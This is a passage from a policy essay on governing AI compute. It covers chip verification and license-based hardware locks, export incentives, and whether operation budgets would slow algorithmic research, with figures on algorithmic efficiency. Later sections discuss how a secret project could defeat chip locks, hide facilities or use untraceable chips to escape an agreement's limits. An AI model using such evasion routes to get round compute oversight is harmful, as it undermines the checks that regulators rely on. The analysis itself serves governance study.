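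Nvidia has since begun to require some checks itself. Around December 1, 2026, it announced that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia introduced the software a year earlier as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips' performance. Such a system might one day report how much computing a customer does, but the new requirement does not limit that amount.

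Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them. It argued that a built-in control would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave government officials a hidden way to read private data.

CNAS also treats the Clipper chip as a mistake, but blames its design. It contrasts the Clipper with the security module in Apple's phones, which blocks unauthorized software while protecting the owner's privacy. Offline licensing likewise needs no secret access to a user's data, and it has no stop command for a hacker to send. Nvidia's objection is still partly valid, because an attacker who blocked the delivery of licenses, or broke into the issuer's systems, could stop many chips at once. Nvidia accepts the principle of licensing for its own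 virtual GPUs.

Nvidia was also trying to reassure customers in China. In July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, even though no US law required tracking or a lock at the time. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put new chip restrictions in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

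A chip that actually depended on foreign signatures would give buyers a better reason to choose another supplier. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose making the guarantee processor's design public so that outsiders can check it for hidden controls. But an open design would not reassure a buyer whose main fear is that the issuer will refuse to renew the license.

### The offer of easier exports

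Supporters reply that a lock could let manufacturers export chips that the government would otherwise block. CNAS recommends that Commerce list the security features that would exempt a chip from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a version of this. A January 2025 rule let companies in many countries each receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, or their equivalent, without an export license. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

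By Burga's figures, 1,700 chips cost $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the certificate would have been worth up to $37.5 million a year in extra sales to each customer. Petrie and Aarne guess that data center operators would normally accept about 1% to 2% in extra costs for flexHEG, or 5% if regulations required it. At 5%, the security features on 1,700 chips would cost about $2 million, which the extra sales could easily justify. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January rule, but it could attach a similar offer to other restrictions.

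Burga's proposal avoids much of the danger of relaxing export controls in exchange for an unproven lock. It tightens the rules for ordinary chips and leaves them unchanged for certified ones, so if the lock were broken, the government would be back in its original position. He also prefers offering an incentive over requiring the mechanisms on every exported chip, because some of them may need years of research.

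However, the incentive might not lead manufacturers to build any locks. Under Burga's draft, a chip could qualify either by proving its location or by having a lock that makes it much less useful in the wrong hands, for example when someone revokes its operating license. Either way, it would also need protection against tampering. Location checks would start to qualify 60 days after the rule appeared, and locks only after ten months. A manufacturer would presumably choose the location check, which is cheaper, ready sooner and less alarming to customers. To get metered licenses, the government would have to offer more for them than for location checks.

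Burga cites a 2016 Commerce Department rule as a precedent. The rule exempted sensitive data from ordinary export controls if the sender encrypted it well enough, and the major US cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. But customers wanted strong encryption even without the exemption. Few would want a chip that someone else can stop, so there would need to be a larger reward for adopting a lock.

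The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves room for rewarding security mechanisms with wider exports, since it would require the Commerce Department to report on whether chips that have them could go to more countries. But the defense package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which Faisal says would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Burga would also exclude China and Russia, because a determined state might defeat the lock.

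The export incentive is weakest for China, the country an international compute budget would most need to include. If the United States does not sell locked chips to China, Chinese laboratories will keep using chips they already own, smuggled chips and chips from Chinese manufacturers. The United States cannot use export rules to put meters in any of these, so China would have to require the locks itself or accept them in an agreement.

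## Would an operation budget slow research on better algorithms?

Suppose China and everyone else accepted the locks, and regulators could limit how many operations each laboratory uses for research. How much this would slow the search for better algorithms depends on how much the search relies on computation. Once a team has found a better algorithm, using it takes little more than new code, and later training runs need fewer operations. Finding it takes ideas, experiments to test them and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. A budget could restrict the experiments and the AI systems, because both use operations, but not the thinking people do themselves.

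### How much computing research uses

Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over several years. Epoch AI compared these totals with its own estimates of the cost of each released model's final training run. The final runs accounted for so little of the total that Epoch AI concluded most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments.

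Research spending has kept growing even when final training runs have not. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's combined spending on research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, but estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A regulator who tracked only individual training runs would have seen OpenAI's compute use fall and missed the projected 80% rise in its development spending.

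Other developers divide their computing in a similar way. In March 2026, Epoch AI found that final runs were also a small share of development spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The example laboratory in the discussion of budgets used half of its operations to serve customers, so a real laboratory may use a larger share for research, which a budget could restrict.

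Spending on experiments overstates the operations they use, however, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, according to Epoch AI. If experiments ran at 20% of a chip's peak speed and final runs at 40%, an hour of experiments would use half as much of an operation budget as an hour of final training. A budget in clock cycles would count the two hours equally, so a regulator who mainly wants to restrict research has one reason to prefer metering clock cycles, even though it is cruder.

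These figures describe laboratories with plenty of chips, which run some experiments that a few more hours of thought would have made unnecessary. Halving their experiments might therefore reduce their progress by much less than half.

### What halving the experiments would do

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output:

R = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

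R is research output, C is experiment compute, and L is research labor, whether from people or AI systems. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. How well one can replace the other depends on r, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory that finds compute 1% cheaper relative to labor will use about 2% more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra ideas go untested for lack of compute.

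The table uses invented quantities for illustration. It sets a at 0.5 and starts with 1 unit of compute and 100 units of labor.

| Elasticity | Output at the start | Half the compute, same labor | Half the compute, half the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.07 | 5 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 15.1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2/(1/C + 1/L). With one unit of compute, output can never exceed 2, however much labor the laboratory adds, and 100 units of labor bring it to 1.98. Output is limited by the compute available for experiments, so halving that compute almost halves output. At an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes R = (0.5√C + 0.5√L)². With the same inputs, labor contributes 5 to the sum in brackets and compute only 0.5, so halving the compute lowers output by about 5%.

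The elasticity matters this much only because the example has so much more labor than compute. If the laboratory started with 100 units of each, halving the compute would lower output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 27% at an elasticity of 2. We should expect a similar imbalance if AI systems start to supply research labor in bulk, which is why people who forecast AI progress argue so much about the elasticity.

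### What laboratories' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity to find out whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up their own improvement without new chips. A strict budget would create almost the same situation, since it would hold computing fixed while algorithms went on improving.

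In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate θA^φF^λ. A is the quality of today's algorithms, F is research effort from a production function like the one above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, F levels off, so progress can run away only if φ is greater than 1. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then produce runaway progress. If the elasticity is above 1, runaway progress requires only that φ + λ > 1, which they think is possible.

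Their data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, then looked at how far the companies had shifted from staff to chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

When they measured compute in plain operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They also measured compute in near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used for training. They did this because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so as models grow, the same number of operations allows fewer useful tests. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate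 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because an operation became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so quickly. Over the same period, compute took up a growing share of research costs and wages a shrinking one. Judged by the price of an operation, it looks as if the laboratories replaced people with cheap computing. Judged by the price of an experiment, they spent a growing share on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

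Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. The one-third figure came from a press report on OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI concluded that most of the company's computing that year went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same across companies and years, but there is no particular reason to think it did.

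The high estimate is also less stable than the low one. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but that understates the difference. The estimates based on experiments stay between −0.77 and 0.13.

Even if the low estimate is right, a budget might not slow research in the way that estimate seems to imply. Suppose a cap on total operations makes a laboratory halve both its research compute and the size of its largest models. It can still run the same number of near-frontier experiments, because each is now half as large. In the model, algorithms would then improve as fast as before, but on smaller AI models. A budget would reduce the number of experiments only if it cut research compute by a larger proportion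 than training compute.

### Could researchers make do with smaller experiments?

Whitfill and Wu cite a 2025 post by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for its summary of the debate. Davidson argues that researchers with a fixed amount of computing could still make progress by testing ideas on smaller models and extrapolating, choosing their experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. Capable AI systems might do all of this better than people. As algorithms improve, training a test model of any given ability also takes fewer operations.

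Running smaller tests could easily more than make up for a budget cut. The example laboratory used 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year on research. If a regulator halved that, the laboratory could still run 250 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, or 2,500 of 10²³. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier x, the number of useful tests that researchers can run with the compute for one full-sized run. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over reliably, x would be 1,000. However, a constant x would not change their conclusions, because labor could make up for missing compute only if researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

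They also reply that better algorithms make both test models and the largest models more capable for the same number of operations. The gap between the two therefore stays just as wide, and researchers who need to test near the frontier are no better off.

Some improvements also hardly show up in small experiments. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from published studies that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language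 models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, so a test on a small model would have badly understated it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A to 200 leaves capability at 10,000, because min(A, T) is still 100. If T then doubles as well, capability rises to 40,000. If this formula held, a cap on training compute would also make further progress in algorithms useless until the cap rose.

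The same paper cautions that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If a budget stopped models from growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help small models, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Inventing an algorithm that is useful at large scale can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. That is about a sixth of the operations in Petrie's sample license for one modern chip. Researchers later needed much larger runs to find out how far the transformer's advantage extended. A budget would therefore have done little to prevent the invention, but it might have delayed researchers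 in learning how useful it was.

### When AI systems do the research

If people do the research, a budget on operations reduces compute (C) but not labor (L). Once AI systems do it, the labor also requires chips, so a budget that covers both uses reduces both C and L. In the last column of the table, halving compute and labor together halves the output at every elasticity. A regulator could then predict the first effect of a cut without knowing the elasticity.

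The prediction stops holding when AI labor needs fewer operations. If better algorithms let AI systems do the same research with half the computing, labor returns to 100 units while experiments stay at half their original level. At an elasticity of 2, output rises from 15.1 to 28.7, close to its level before the budget. At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only from 0.99 to 0.995. The budget would still slow research substantially only if experiments were indispensable.

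*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI systems could become better researchers. They could do more research per operation, so a fixed budget would allow more research. They could also take over tasks that only people could do before, which would move unmetered human work onto chips, where a meter can count it. The paper leaves out experiments, so its results cannot show how much a budget would slow research as a whole.

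AI labor still uses a modest share of AI companies' compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of all its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 5–10% of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments.

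A laboratory could therefore protect its AI labor when a budget shrinks. If AI-driven work took 12% of research compute and the regulator halved the total, the laboratory could leave that work untouched and cut everything else by 57%. Whether this would be wise again depends on the elasticity. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but still lags well behind them at choosing goals. An assistant with those strengths mostly increases the number of experiments a team would like to run, so its value would fall quickly if the team had no chips to run them on.

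*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a limit that counts experiments and AI labor together. A company would log all its computing, classify each job and publish each category's share about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In a hypothetical example, work that makes models more capable falls from about two-thirds of a company's computing to 20%, and the share for customers rises to 51%. The company would probably resist this less than having to leave chips idle, because its chips keep running and its revenue might even grow.

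But the limit is on research's share of computing, and the total is growing. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, 20% of next year's total would be more than two-thirds of this year's. Research computing would pass its old level after about ten months, unless the share kept falling or the regulator also capped the total. Metered licenses could help enforce such a cap, and Dean and Larsen's scheme would supply a judgment about what each job is for, which the chips cannot.

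### What happened at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most detailed recent evidence on AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

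METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That analysis would have been the most useful part of the report for a regulator planning a research budget.

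Taken at face value, METR's finding suggests that labor can do a lot without matching growth in compute, which would make a limit on experiments rather weak. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this reading in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that ruling out training compute as the explanation does not rule out research compute, and that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

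Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, a production function with an elasticity of 1. If AI doubles effective labor and the company also doubles research compute, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

A research budget would prevent the matching increase in chips. In the same model, doubling the labor while compute stays fixed makes progress 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and halving compute alone slows it by 27%. Tadepalli concludes that his argument supports rules that restrict research compute.

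He assumes that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant price. If each extra chip cost more than the last, the company would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, the price would have to rise about 2.5 times for every doubling of compute to restore METR's 80%. The summary also reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that the work was now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code.

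Anthropic's spending loosely fits Tadepalli's account. The $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 averages about $4.5 billion a quarter, and You puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If the two figures count the same things, quarterly spending on computing more than doubled within months. Some of the increase must have gone to serving customers, whose demand was also rising, so the figures cannot show how much went to research.

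The question of credit also has practical consequences. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies only if the cause is plausibly AI doing the research and not growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it credited an above-trend result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. A month later, though, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in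 an interview reported by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things. A budget would work best if Google's explanation, more compute, is correct. It would still have some effect if METR's explanation is correct, provided that it covers the AI systems that do the research. Neither company was short of chips during these measurements, so the evidence cannot show how well its researchers would have adapted to a shortage. The case for limiting only experiments and leaving AI labor uncounted looks weak under either explanation.

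### Which research a budget would slow

Theory done by people would continue as before. AI systems that did theory would use metered operations, but a budget set with experiments in mind would probably leave them enough. Much practical work on making calculations faster would also continue. Barnett cataloged 36 innovations used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and nine of them needed a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these perform exactly the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, was tested on machines with a combined speed equal to the peak speed of about 50 H100s. An operation budget would have allowed such a short test, though a limit on the number of chips might have prevented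 it.

A budget would have to be extremely tight to stop small experiments. Barnett asked which of the 36 innovations would have fit under various caps, based on the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have fit under a cap of roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One modern chip could perform that many operations in two months. The example laboratory's halved research budget of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would cover 125,000 projects of this size a year, so 1,250 would succeed even if 99 out of 100 failed.

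Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea works at scale, so they understate how much computing a laboratory uses. They also cover only methods that developers of open models described in public. On the other hand, researchers short of computing would waste less of it. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as laws.

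A budget would be most effective against larger experiments, and research seems to be moving toward them. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical one will take about 10²⁴ operations by 2028. The halved budget would then allow 250 such projects a year, and if 99 out of 100 failed, two or three would succeed. A laboratory would probably not accept that failure rate when each attempt used so many operations. It would test more ideas on small models first, and it would mainly lose the ideas that look unimpressive until somebody tries them at full size, as the transformer might have looked.

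The effect is hardest to predict for methods that improve a finished model, such as training it further to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI notes that this kind of training yields a different amount of capability per operation than initial training. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, gave developers about two extra years of progress during 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in computing costs. If gains that large take so few operations, a budget based on experience with initial training would easily allow them.

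Experiments on better algorithms may not always need so little computing. Barnett notes that developers are using more and more computing for reinforcement learning. A budget that hardly affects this research today could restrict it severely in a few years. But the easiest gains come first, when each experiment needs the least computing, so if a regulator waited until experiments needed much more, researchers would already have made those gains.

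## What happens to a fixed budget as algorithms become more efficient?

Once researchers have found a better algorithm, a laboratory can do more with the same allowance. Effective compute expresses this by multiplying the operations a laboratory uses by how much its algorithms get out of each one:

E = A × C

A chip can count the operations it performs, but it can't measure how efficient the algorithms are. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory can comply with a fixed budget of 6 × 10²⁶ operations and still do work that would have taken 18 × 10²⁶ the year before.

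The same growth reduces the compute needed for each existing capability. If A grows by a factor of g every year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀/gᵗ after t years. With g = 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Training it now would take 100,000 chips 29 days, but in two years 11,000 of the same chips could do it in the same time.

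The growth rate also determines how long a delay a cut causes. If a regulator halves a budget and g is 3, better algorithms make up the loss in 7.6 months, unless the cut also slows the research that produces them.

### How fast efficiency is rising

The familiar estimate that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. Governance proposals still use it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calculate from it that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from a 2024 study.

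Newer estimates are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds growth of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's own best guess is about 10 times a year, and he gives 80% odds that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works. Its data give 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how one averages them, and its overall forecast for the following year was 20.

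The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed to train it in 29 days | Time to make up for a halved budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (low) | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 39,000 | 18 months |
| 3 times (historical) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 7.6 months |
| 10 times (middle) | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 3.6 months |
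| 60 times (high) | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 | 2 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The estimate of 1.6 leaves out better data. The estimate of 60 covers only catching up, or matching an ability that some model already has, and a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and its model's answers. People who replied to the full MIRI post thought 60 was an overestimate but 3 was too low. Even estimates that agree may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of between 3 and 4 times a year, but one is for initial training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one is based on the prices of running models.

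The data are also thin. A common method is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly their training compute fell. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year, which is implausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found a median gain of about 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Statistical models avoid such results but need doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that this assumption might have made one of his own estimates up to nine times too high.

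A regulator therefore can't look up g. A value of 3 for g is a reasonable starting point for calculations, but a poor basis for a rule that has to hold for several years.

### Where the formula breaks down

Nobody observes A directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that extra training compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That remainder includes several different things.

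The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the scale of the training run. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so a single value of A cannot describe it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew from 2017 to 2025. Had every run been held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown 1.9 times a year, almost entirely because of the switch to transformers. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two years, rather than the 1.1 × 10²⁵ it would take if efficiency tripled each year. A cap would therefore last longer, but the rate may be quite different for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a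 hundred million times larger.

Better data accounts for another part of the remainder. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain and attributes much of it to better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the operations used to train the larger model. A laboratory on a tight budget could likewise benefit from a rival's operations, and outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign adds, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

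Models can also improve after training by computing for longer before they answer. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A cap on training does not restrict how long a finished model runs. This is also true of the cap Scher and colleagues propose on further training of existing models, which is 10²³ operations, a tenth of their limit for new ones.

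### Who gains from better algorithms

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency, which includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets better performance for the same money. As a result, the biggest spenders reach a new capability first and have advanced further by the time others reach it.

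Suppose three developers have fixed training budgets of 10²⁶, 10²⁵ and 10²³ operations, and some capability would take 10²⁷ operations today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), the largest developer reaches that capability in 2.1 years, the middle one in 4.2 and the smallest in 8.4. By the time the smallest reaches it, the largest can train models that would take 10³⁰ operations with today's methods.

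Suppose a regulator caps every run at 10²⁵. The largest developer then has to wait 4.2 years, the same as the middle one, while the smallest still takes 8.4. The cap delays the first arrival of the capability by about two years, but it also cuts the time between the first developer and the last from 6.3 years to 4.2. Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use that interval to test for dangers and build defenses before the capability spreads. With a cap, they would have to do more of this work before anyone had the capability.

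Even without a cap, the leaders can also lose their advantage on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later gains mostly helped others catch up. But leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Two companies with equal operation budgets may therefore have very different amounts of effective compute, and the regulator would not know which had more.

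Some dangerous abilities may never need much computing. Pilz and colleagues point out that tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help someone design a biological weapon, and that AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train. That is a hundredth of the lowest threshold Scher and colleagues propose.

### When the necessary chips fit in a container

Koopmanschap and Barten examine which parts of an international agreement stop working as violations require fewer chips. They expect chips in monitored buildings to remain controllable, because inspectors and devices can check each one and, as a last resort, somebody can cut the building's power. New chips should remain traceable because so few companies can make them. However, finding hidden facilities becomes intractable.

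The table combines their facility sizes with the speed assumed earlier for one chip. The last two columns show when a year's work in such a facility would be enough for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Power | Visible signs | Operations in a year | Enough at g = 3 | Enough at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Now | Now |
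| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | In 1.9 years | In 11 months |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | None, since it fits in a 12-meter container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | In 4 years | In 1.9 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities of 10,000 chips mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. This judgment rests on a single study of satellite images, whose method found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would not show whether one exists, because an owner can generate power on site. They also estimate that, of 20.2 million AI chips produced, around a million may be impossible to trace to an owner.

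A working lock would help because it stops even chips that nobody has found. The danger comes from chips that have no lock and chips whose owners have defeated it, and rising efficiency makes both more serious. The secret project Petrie had in mind could spend $100,000 on unlocking each of 10,000 chips. If more efficient algorithms meant it needed only 1,000, it could spend $1 million on each with the same budget. A lock that was strong enough when the chip left the factory could therefore become too weak even if methods of attack didn't improve.

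In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report from August, Sytsma (2026) describes each actor as weighing a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, including many that the authorities would not trust with it. The burden of enforcement then grows, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same. Sytsma does not think failure is inevitable, because it requires three conditions at once and policy can influence two of them.

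Measures that raise the cost of a capability, such as export controls, mainly deter actors for whom it is only just worth the price, and the delay they create is limited. If a control made a capability ten times as expensive and only algorithmic progress reduced the cost, the delay would be about two years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. Sytsma recommends enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Licensing partly meets this condition, because signing another license costs almost nothing, but investigating another owner does not get cheaper. Sytsma would use the delay to protect the other inputs an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread.

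### Lowering the cap

An issuer can tighten a budget without changing any hardware by signing smaller allowances. To keep a cap of 10²⁶ operations equally strict at g = 3, it would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. This offsets rising efficiency if the regulator has the right rate. If the regulator plans for 3 and the true rate is 10, the cap allows 11 times the intended effective compute after two years. If it plans for 10 and the true rate is 1.6, the cap by then allows only a thirty-ninth of the intended amount, too little to retrain many of today's models.

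Current rules do not include such a schedule. The EU's AI Act allows officials to update its threshold but sets no automatic formula, as Ansari points out. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would both have to approve a change. If they disagreed, the number would stay the same and the real limit would loosen every year. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the agreement and require both countries' consent to suspend it.

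A falling cap also brings smaller projects under control. If Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 unmonitored H100s also fell threefold each year, it would be about five chips after the first year and two after the second. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

### Capping the total or removing chips

A cap on the total computing operations a company performs avoids the loopholes of a cap on single runs, and it also covers the extra computation models use to reason for longer. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces more each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the improvement at about 2.5 times a year, combining several estimates and giving most weight to the efficiency of running models. At that rate, an unchanged allowance would support about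 six times as much AI research labor after two years. The paper's range of 1.5 to 7.5 times a year would give between two and 56 times as much.

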